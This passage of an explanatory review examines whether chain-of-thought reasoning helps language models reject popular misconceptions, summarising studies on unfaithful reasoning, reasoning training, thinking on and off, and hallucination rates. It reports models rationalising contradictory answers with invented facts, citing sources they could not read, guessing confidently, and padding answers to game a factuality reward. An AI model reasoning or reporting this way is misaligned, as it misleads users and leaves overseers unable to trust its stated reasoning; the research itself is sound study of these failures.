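A further experiment shows that a model can abandon an answer it settled on early. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. But when the researchers supplied incorrect reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers. So models that could usually answer correctly without the reasoning still followed it when it was wrong. A model that would reject the gum myth at once could still end up with the wrong answer if its own reasoning contained a bad enough step.

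### The activation-patching study of TruthfulQA

*Bypassing the Rationale* is the most direct test of whether a chain of thought can override a misconception. The experiment is too weak for its near-zero result to show that reasoning about myths is nearly always post hoc.

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The researchers ran each question with and without a reasoning section. They then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run, and measured how much the log-probability of a given answer fell. As a control, they did the same at random positions outside the reasoning.

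If *R* is the fall from patching the reasoning and *C* is the fall from patching the control positions, the index for each layer of the model is

(*R* − *C*) / (*R* + *C*).

Negative values count as zero, and so do cases where both drops in log-probability are negligible. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that only the reasoning positions mattered.

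The researchers tested ten TruthfulQA questions, each with a true answer and a popular false one. Of the 20 resulting values, 17 were zero and the largest was 0.009. On 20 school arithmetic problems, the values ranged from 0 to 0.87.

The main problem is that the TruthfulQA prompts contained no reasoning. Each consisted of the question, the words "Let's think step by step" and then the prepared answer, so the index measured the influence of a five-word cue. The arithmetic prompts did include worked reasoning, which could explain the whole difference between the two sets.

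The patching may also have hidden an effect. In the TruthfulQA runs without the cue, the answer came right after the question, so the activations copied into the cue's positions probably came from words of the answer. This could make that answer more likely, and the method records any such increase as zero.

The evidence that the model favoured some myths from the outset is also doubtful. The false answer had the higher log-probability on six of the ten questions, but these log-probabilities are summed over all the words in an answer, which penalizes longer answers, as MC1 does. A short myth can therefore score higher than a longer correction even when the model favours neither.

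The ten questions were the first ten in the file, and the paper does not name the model that answered them. The researchers point out that a model could process the reasoning in an early layer and store the result elsewhere, so patching a later layer would miss the effect. The experiment shows only that a short cue with nothing after it had little measurable influence on a few prepared answers. A proper test would have the model write its own reasoning about several hundred myths and would compare answers of similar length.

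### Good reasons for contradictory answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) detected rationalization without altering the reasoning. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. The answers to "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?" cannot both be "yes".

The study used 4,834 such pairs about fairly obscure places, people, books, films and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general preference, such as a tendency to say "yes" when asked whether one book was longer than another.

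The table gives the percentage of unfaithful pairs for each model. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (text prediction only) | 3.25% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
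| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Thinking greatly reduced the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because the model declined to answer more often when it lacked the facts. With the 1,024-token limit, it gave no clear answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With the 64,000-token limit, that figure was 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" that it had declined to give with less thinking.

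The lowest unfaithfulness rates are hard to interpret. One of the researchers checked a sample of the pairs that had passed the filters by hand and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. Nine of the 16 entries in the table have unfaithfulness rates below that, so ambiguity might explain some of their contradictions, though it cannot explain a rate of 13%.

#### Two examples of the reasoning

Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and also the reverse. The model put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages both times. It put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses when asked whether that book was longer, but at about 600 in all ten when asked the reverse. As a result, it usually answered "yes" to both questions. The comparison within each response was sound, so a reader who saw only one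 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The other example comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. When asked whether the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*, the model answered "yes" in all 25 attempts. It also answered "yes" in 23 of 25 attempts at the reverse question. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but varied the date of the other film, giving 1990 in one response and 2013 in another. About a third of its chains of thought expressed some uncertainty about the dates, but none of its final answers did. When the researchers turned thinking off and asked only for the date, the model replied that it did not have that information.

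In both examples, the model seems to have been biased toward "yes" and produced a fact to match. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the word order may instead change which facts the model recalls. In that case, the false date would have caused the wrong answer, and this would be misleading reasoning.

Two findings favour rationalization. In a typical model, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of the unfaithful pairs, which differences in recall cannot explain. For instance, when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes to show that it is not. Asked the reverse, it often answered "no" again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The researchers also used Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason to predict about two thirds of the variation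 in how often it would answer "yes" to each type of question. But in about half of the unfaithful pairs only the facts changed, which either rationalization or differences in recall could explain.

#### Applying the method to myths

These models were defending a habit of saying "yes" or "no", not a popular belief. They also had little knowledge of the subjects, so they could change a page count or a date without contradicting anything they had learned. A model defending the gum myth has probably learned the relevant facts. It could still defend the myth using only true statements, by mentioning that the body cannot digest gum and leaving out that the gut moves indigestible things along. Researchers who manually inspected reasoning about false presuppositions found a similar tendency to recall only supporting evidence.

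Paired questions could still reveal when reasoning defends an answer already chosen. A researcher might ask "Does swallowed gum stay in the stomach for years?" and, separately, "Does swallowed gum leave the body within days?" If the model answered "yes" to both but mentioned the movement of the gut only in reply to the second question, it would have been able to produce the decisive fact but left it out when arguing for the myth.

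### Thinking more without testing the guess

A model could reject a myth by looking for evidence against its first idea, but longer reasoning does not necessarily include such a search. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failing to Falsify*, using a number game that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960 to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

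In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them, which is any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. Testing 1, 2, 3 would be more useful because it breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one.

Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 models play 80 games with a range of hidden rules. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fit the hidden rule. The researchers counted how many of the proposed triples did not fit the model's current guess. The table compares three Qwen3 models with thinking off and on, and gives the published ratios as percentages.

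| Model | Rules found, thinking off | Rules found, thinking on | Tests that broke the guess, thinking off | Tests that broke the guess, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

All three models found more rules with thinking on, even though they tried to disprove their guesses less often. Thinking must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses. The measure is imperfect, because a test that agrees with a guess can still disprove it when the real rule is narrower. The researchers mostly used broad rules, so this matters less.

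With thinking on, Qwen3-32B found 61% of the rules instead of 41% when prompted to pick a property of its last test and try the opposite. The share of its tests that violated its own guess rose from 12% to 35%. The instruction also raised the other thinking models' success rates.

In the game, the model receives a reliable answer from outside after every test, whereas a model answering a misconception question about gum can check its idea only against what it learned in training. If it learned the right facts, though, an instruction to look for counterevidence might help it use them. It could consider, as Milov did, what doctors would find if the seven-year story were true.

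## Reasoning-trained models compared with ordinary models

Reasoning training teaches a model to write before it answers, and it also changes the model's parameters. It could therefore make a model better or worse at rejecting the gum myth in ways that a new prompt cannot. Two studies from 2025 compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and reached opposite conclusions about DeepSeek-R1.

### More false answers on TruthfulQA

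Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, the models answered in their own words, and a version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose judged the answers. GPT-4 judged the answers on HalluQA, a set of 450 questions in Chinese. On HaluEval, the models had to choose the correct one of two answers to each question, so no judge was needed.

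One pair was R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Another was QwQ and Qwen2.5, two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba. In the other four, the reasoning model was a small one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, a process called distillation.

Li and Ng report that the reasoning models gave more false answers on all three sets. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the six pairs. The last row shows two OpenAI models that Li and Ng also tested but did not count among the six.

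| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → distilled Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → distilled Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

On TruthfulQA, QwQ scored 23.2% and the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 18.2%. R1's 7.8-point drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.4-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 could easily be.

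Some of these scores are too low to be credible measures of knowledge. Guessing would score 50% on HaluEval, yet the distilled Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. A model could score that low by choosing wrong answers only if it could distinguish most of the right answers and avoided them. Many responses probably contained no answer that the scoring software could read. The prompt required the final answer alone between two tags, and Li and Ng list incomplete output among the causes of R1's errors.

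The TruthfulQA scores also differ widely from other measurements. Cheng and colleagues, using a different judge, found Llama-3.1-8B truthful on 65.7% of the same 817 questions, compared with 26.4% here. That 39-point gap is larger than any difference between paired models in the table.

The pairs are not perfectly matched either. DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen-7B from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, but Li and Ng compared it with the general assistant. They also prompted the ordinary models to reason first, so the comparison shows what reasoning training adds to prompted reasoning. It does not show how reasoning-trained models compare with ordinary models that answer directly.

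Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was correct but the final answer contradicted it. In others, R1 found the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Li and Ng did not examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample can't show how often R1's reasoning helped.

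### Better recall after the full training pipeline

DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, while OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave more false answers than the earlier o1. Yao and colleagues suspected that training methods explained these conflicting results, and compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, checked each answer against a reference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

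| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
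| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Distilled Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Distilled Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Distilled Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Distilled Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with the full pipeline improved on both sets, although the SimpleQA gains of Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B are small and could be due to chance. Most of the other models lost accuracy on at least one set, some by a large margin.

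The groups differ in more than training method. In three of the four full-pipeline pairs, the ordinary model was a chat assistant or the same model with thinking off. In the other two groups, it was mostly a text-prediction model given three solved examples. If assistant training reduces a model's recall, the full-pipeline models were compared with weaker baselines. But GLM-4-Z1-32B improved on a text-prediction model, so weaker baselines can't be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing models rather than training their own, so data, length of training and settings also varied.

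#### Loops and mismatched answers

Two kinds of failure were more common in the wrong answers of models with partial training. In flaw repetition, a model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line and never gave an answer. In a think–answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the reasoning reached. A distilled Qwen model asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers settled hesitantly on the cornetist Freddie Keppard, then named Fred Hager. (The paper marks Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

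On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers contained flaw repetition and 4.3% contained a mismatch, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two failures affected at most 0.656 × (14.7% + 4.3%) = 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would have answered all of those correctly without these failures, the failures would explain only 12.5 points of its 20.1-point fall.

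Yao and colleagues also tested whether models had become more certain of wrong answers. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured a model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. If confidence matched accuracy, a model would be right on about 70% of the questions where seven of its ten answers agree. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 14.6 to 12.0 points for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but widened from 11.4 to 15.6 points for DeepMath-Zero and from 11.0 to 18.3 for Qwen3-14B.

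The evidence is weak for their further claim that partial training erases information about uncertainty from a model's internal activations. They trained a small classifier to predict from those activations whether the model would answer correctly. Nine of the ten reported classifier accuracies match the models' TriviaQA scores to the decimal, which suggests either a mistake in the table or a classifier that always predicted a correct answer.

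DeepMath-Zero lost the most accuracy of the four models measured even though its parameters changed least, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the losses well. The model may still contain the knowledge but fail to use it.

### Why the studies disagree about R1

The choice of comparison model can't explain the disagreement, because both studies compared R1 with the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.

The GPT-3 judge for TruthfulQA may have misgraded R1's longer answers, which could explain part of the drop. But R1 also lost 8.0 points on HalluQA, where GPT-4 was the judge, and 18.8 on HaluEval, which used no judge. A failure to read R1's final answers could have lowered all three scores.

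The questions differ too. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly test whether a model can recall a fact, which reasoning often helps it do, while TruthfulQA tests whether it gives the fact rather than a popular falsehood. R1 could have become better at recall and worse at avoiding popular falsehoods. But its largest loss was on HaluEval, which isn't a collection of popular myths. R1 scored 51.8% there, about what guessing would produce, which is hard to reconcile with its 79% on TriviaQA, where it saw no answer options.

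The two studies also score "I don't know" differently, since it counts as truthful on TruthfulQA but earns nothing on SimpleQA. As an invented example, suppose V3 answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 20 and gets 30 wrong, while R1 answers all 100 and gets 58 right. R1's accuracy is then 8 points higher than V3's, but its truthfulness is only 58%, compared with 70% for V3. Neither study reports how often V3 and R1 declined.

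Yao and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, but it is about recall. Only Li and Ng's figures concern misconceptions, and the problems with HaluEval and the Llama score make them weak evidence that reasoning training makes models repeat more myths.

#### R1 and QwQ in long answers

A third comparison found R1 less accurate than V3 when giving detailed answers, such as short biographies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested R1 and QwQ on six sets of prompts that call for such answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Software broke each response into separate claims and checked them against web search results. On average, the search results supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. The figure was 38.3% for QwQ and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

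QwQ's answers were less precise than Qwen's but contained more supported claims, 27.3 compared with 21.9. R1's answers were less precise than V3's and also contained fewer supported claims, 27.0 compared with 30.7. A claim that search doesn't support may still be true, but precision fell on all six sets. When asked about swallowed gum, a reasoning model might reject the claim that it stays in the body for seven years and then add several false details about digestion. TruthfulQA's short reference answers would be a poor test of those details.

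Chen and colleagues reversed the drop by changing the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason and rewarded it for the share of its claims that search results supported. That share rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. They added a smaller reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, because models otherwise learned to pad their answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law. The researchers didn't train a non-reasoning model on the same reward, so the study doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

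No study has settled whether improving a model's reasoning reduces its factual accuracy. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an experiment in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. They found none among 58 sources, which included work by Li and Ng, Yao and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues. They note that the trade-off is therefore unproven but not ruled out.

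### Why a confident error might survive training

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical reason to expect false answers from reasoning models. Take one training question, and let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. The reward *R*(*y*) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward *J*, and the gradient that tells the training how to adjust the model, are

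*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) π(*y*)

∇*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*).

If the model always gives the same wrong answer, π(*y*) is zero for every other answer and *R*(*y*) is zero for the one it gives. Every term is zero, so the gradient is zero and doesn't change the model.

The result holds exactly only when the model is certain. Otherwise, it depends on whether any of the model's attempts is right. R1's training used sixteen attempts per question. If a model gives the gum myth 90% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time, at least one attempt will be right in 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% of such groups. When exactly one is right, it gets an advantage of +3.9, so training strongly reinforces it. With a 1% chance of a right answer, only 15% of groups contain one, and with a 0.1% chance only 1.6% do. The problem is serious for errors that a model makes nearly every time, but not for most others.

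The argument also applies only to questions in the training set, and reasoning training contains few questions about popular myths. If a myth never comes up, the model gets no reward for its answer, however uncertain it is. Training on mathematics could still change the answer indirectly, in either direction, but the theorem doesn't predict which.

A zero gradient explains why a false answer persists, but not why R1 was less truthful than V3. The largest drops in Li and Ng's table are for the distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on worked solutions without reinforcement learning.

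Li and Ng make two other arguments about right-or-wrong rewards. The first is that the training signal is erratic when right answers are rare. If the model is right 1% of the time, the standard deviation of the gradient is about ten times its average. The second is that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right ones, which Li and Ng expect to produce more false statements. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is specific to facts, and reinforcement learning works in mathematics despite the same difficulties.

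### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng's remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method splits a chain of thought into sentences, and a second model compares each one with a relevant passage from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with remarks such as "Wait". The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

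The method then adjusts the training signal sentence by sentence. Normally, every word of a response gets the same advantage, so training makes a false statement in a successful response more likely. This method flips the sign of the advantage for false sentences in responses that did better than average and for true sentences in responses that did worse. If a chain of thought correctly stated that the gut moves indigestible things along but still ended with the myth, training would make that statement more likely and the conclusion less likely. The model would also have something to learn from when all its answers were wrong.

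Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the percentages of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text prediction only | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
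| Qwen2.5-7B, assistant | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

TruthfulQA scores rose by 15 to 20 points, even though the training questions were not about misconceptions. Some of this may reflect better formatting, since two of the models started well below chance on HaluEval. Li and Ng's method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, but they compared the two only on mathematics and HaluEval, so we don't know how much the sentence scores contributed to the TruthfulQA gain. The gains are still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably makes models less truthful, because these models went through it.

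### Answers corrected and spoiled by thinking

Comparisons between separately trained models always mix the effect of reasoning with other differences. Turning thinking on and off in one model avoids most of this problem. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA and tracked each question. All columns except the last are percentages of all questions.

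| Qwen3 model | Right with thinking off | Right with thinking on | Corrected | Spoiled | Share of right direct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 24.7 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 22% |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 56.4 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 62.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 10% |

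Thinking helped every model overall, but even the largest got a tenth of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without thinking. On Natural Questions, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Thinking changed 9.4% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong.

These figures overstate the effect of thinking, because some answers would have changed by chance on a second direct run, and the sampling settings differed slightly between the two modes. "I don't know" also counted as wrong, so some spoiled answers may be cases where the model became more cautious.

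One of the examples resembles a misconception. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, Qwen3 correctly answered Australia with thinking off. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning behind spoiled answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". After expressing such doubt in mathematics, a model can recheck its calculation, but here it could check its first answer only against other associations, and it switched to a more familiar one.

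#### Training against spoiled answers

To train models out of this habit, Wang and colleagues made two of every eight attempts at a question direct answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every attempt includes reasoning, so the training never compares reasoning with answering directly.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model is right half the time with thinking and always right without it. The average reward is 0.5 if every attempt uses thinking, but 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 if a quarter of the attempts skip it. In the mixed group, a right answer reached by thinking is 0.375 above average instead of 0.5, and a wrong one is 0.625 below average instead of 0.5. The training therefore discourages thinking when it leads the model away from a right answer it would have given directly, and encourages thinking on questions where direct answers fail.

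The new method raised the average score across six factual question sets from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the same questions with thinking in every attempt produced much smaller gains, to 23.3% and 27.9%. The new method also reduced the share of spoiled answers and did not harm the models' performance in mathematics. The researchers selected training questions on which results differed clearly between thinking on and thinking off, and a random selection produced almost no gain. Misconception questions that a model gets right only with thinking off would be good candidates for such a set, though nobody seems to have tried them.

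### Thinking and the willingness to answer

Counting only corrected and spoiled answers leaves out cases where the model declines to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) counts right, wrong and declined answers separately. The table shows the percentage of each for 800 SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have no setting that turns thinking off completely, so their "off" figures are for the lowest setting, which produced no reasoning on average.

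| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

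Thinking affected the models in at least three ways. GPT-5 recalled many more answers and made fewer errors. Qwen3-8B recalled no more answers but declined to answer far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more answers, but it also attempted many questions it would otherwise have declined, and got most of those wrong.

Under TruthfulQA's scoring, Qwen3-8B's score would have risen from 22.9% to 70.0% even though its knowledge had not improved. Gemini's would have fallen from 70.9% to 51.9% even though it gave nearly twice as many right answers. A change like Gemini's in R1 would explain why Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy while Li and Ng found lower truthfulness.

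#### More thinking after the first few hundred words

Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking in 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. More thinking did little to improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning on its highest setting as on its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed.

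With more reasoning, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. With less reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong.

Only two models made consistently fewer errors with more thinking, mainly because they declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, 93% of the errors that Grok-3 mini stopped making became "I don't know", as did 89% for a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen. On a misconception question, declining would keep a model from repeating the gum myth, but the user still wouldn't learn what happens to swallowed gum.

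The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can become more confident in a guess without new evidence. Asked about an award, it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then cited a CV and a web page that it had no means of reading, and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning on the low setting and 17% on the high one. The high setting produced more than eight times as much text, so the wrong answer actually appeared about three times as far from the start as on the low setting.

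They explain the flat accuracy with a result from information theory. Without outside sources, a model can only process what its parameters already contain, so more thinking can't add information about the right answer. When they gave GPT-5 mini a search tool for another set of questions, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%, but without the tool it made no difference. The limit matters less for the gum question, because most large models have probably learned the correction already.

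*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* also found that models commit more readily with reasoning, giving fewer neutral responses to questions that assume something false. All of these on-off comparisons may understate the effect of reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of six models with thinking controls, found that models keep thinking when told not to, and write out reasoning before the answer. Where this happens, the "off" scores already include some of the effect.

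### Current models and the tests they take

There appear to be no public results comparing how the strongest models of late 2026 answer common-misconception questions with thinking on and with it off. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison on models whose thinking they can't turn off, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

More information is available about how models answer questions on obscure facts. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, launched with 6,000 questions in six subject areas. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by answering wrongly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

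The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates:

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
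| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

All four are recent models from leading developers, yet one guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer and another on almost none. Reasoning ability evidently doesn't determine how readily a model guesses. The guessing rate doesn't measure knowledge either. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

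These rates are weak evidence about how models handle the gum myth, since a model that rarely guesses may still assign high confidence to a popular falsehood. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate would protect users from such a myth only if the model were also uncertain about it.

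## Questions that take a false claim for granted

Someone who believes that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for years may ask how to get it out sooner, or want help with a leaflet warning children about it, and never question the belief itself. The model then has to correct the belief without being asked, and models fail to do this far more often than they answer a direct question about it incorrectly.

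### Asked about or assumed

Invented things show the difference clearly because models have no true details about them to recall. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some of their questions asked models whether the thing existed, and others assumed it did. The table gives the percentage of responses about invented terms that treated the term as real.

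| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort (reasoning) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort (reasoning) | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |

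At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B confirmed only 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but accepted 73% when asked where they were discovered, a question that assumes they exist.

Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning ones, but the models come from different families, and Gemma 3, a non-reasoning model, did worst. GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less when it reasoned more. This comparison is also uncertain, because the model often ran out of space at medium effort and the researchers counted only the attempts that reached an answer.

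### Five strengths of assumption

Popular myths differ from invented terms because the model has probably learned both the myth and its correction. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested models on real claims with reasoning off and on. They collected about 13,000 claims, most of them from a game in which players used Wikipedia articles to write statements that would fool other people. The collection also included 1,945 health claims that experts had checked and 693 scientific claims based on research papers.

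The researchers put each claim into five queries that assumed it more and more strongly. For the gum myth, the queries would look roughly like this:

| Strength | Query |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Is it true that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years? |
| Mild | I've heard that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years. What do you know about it? |
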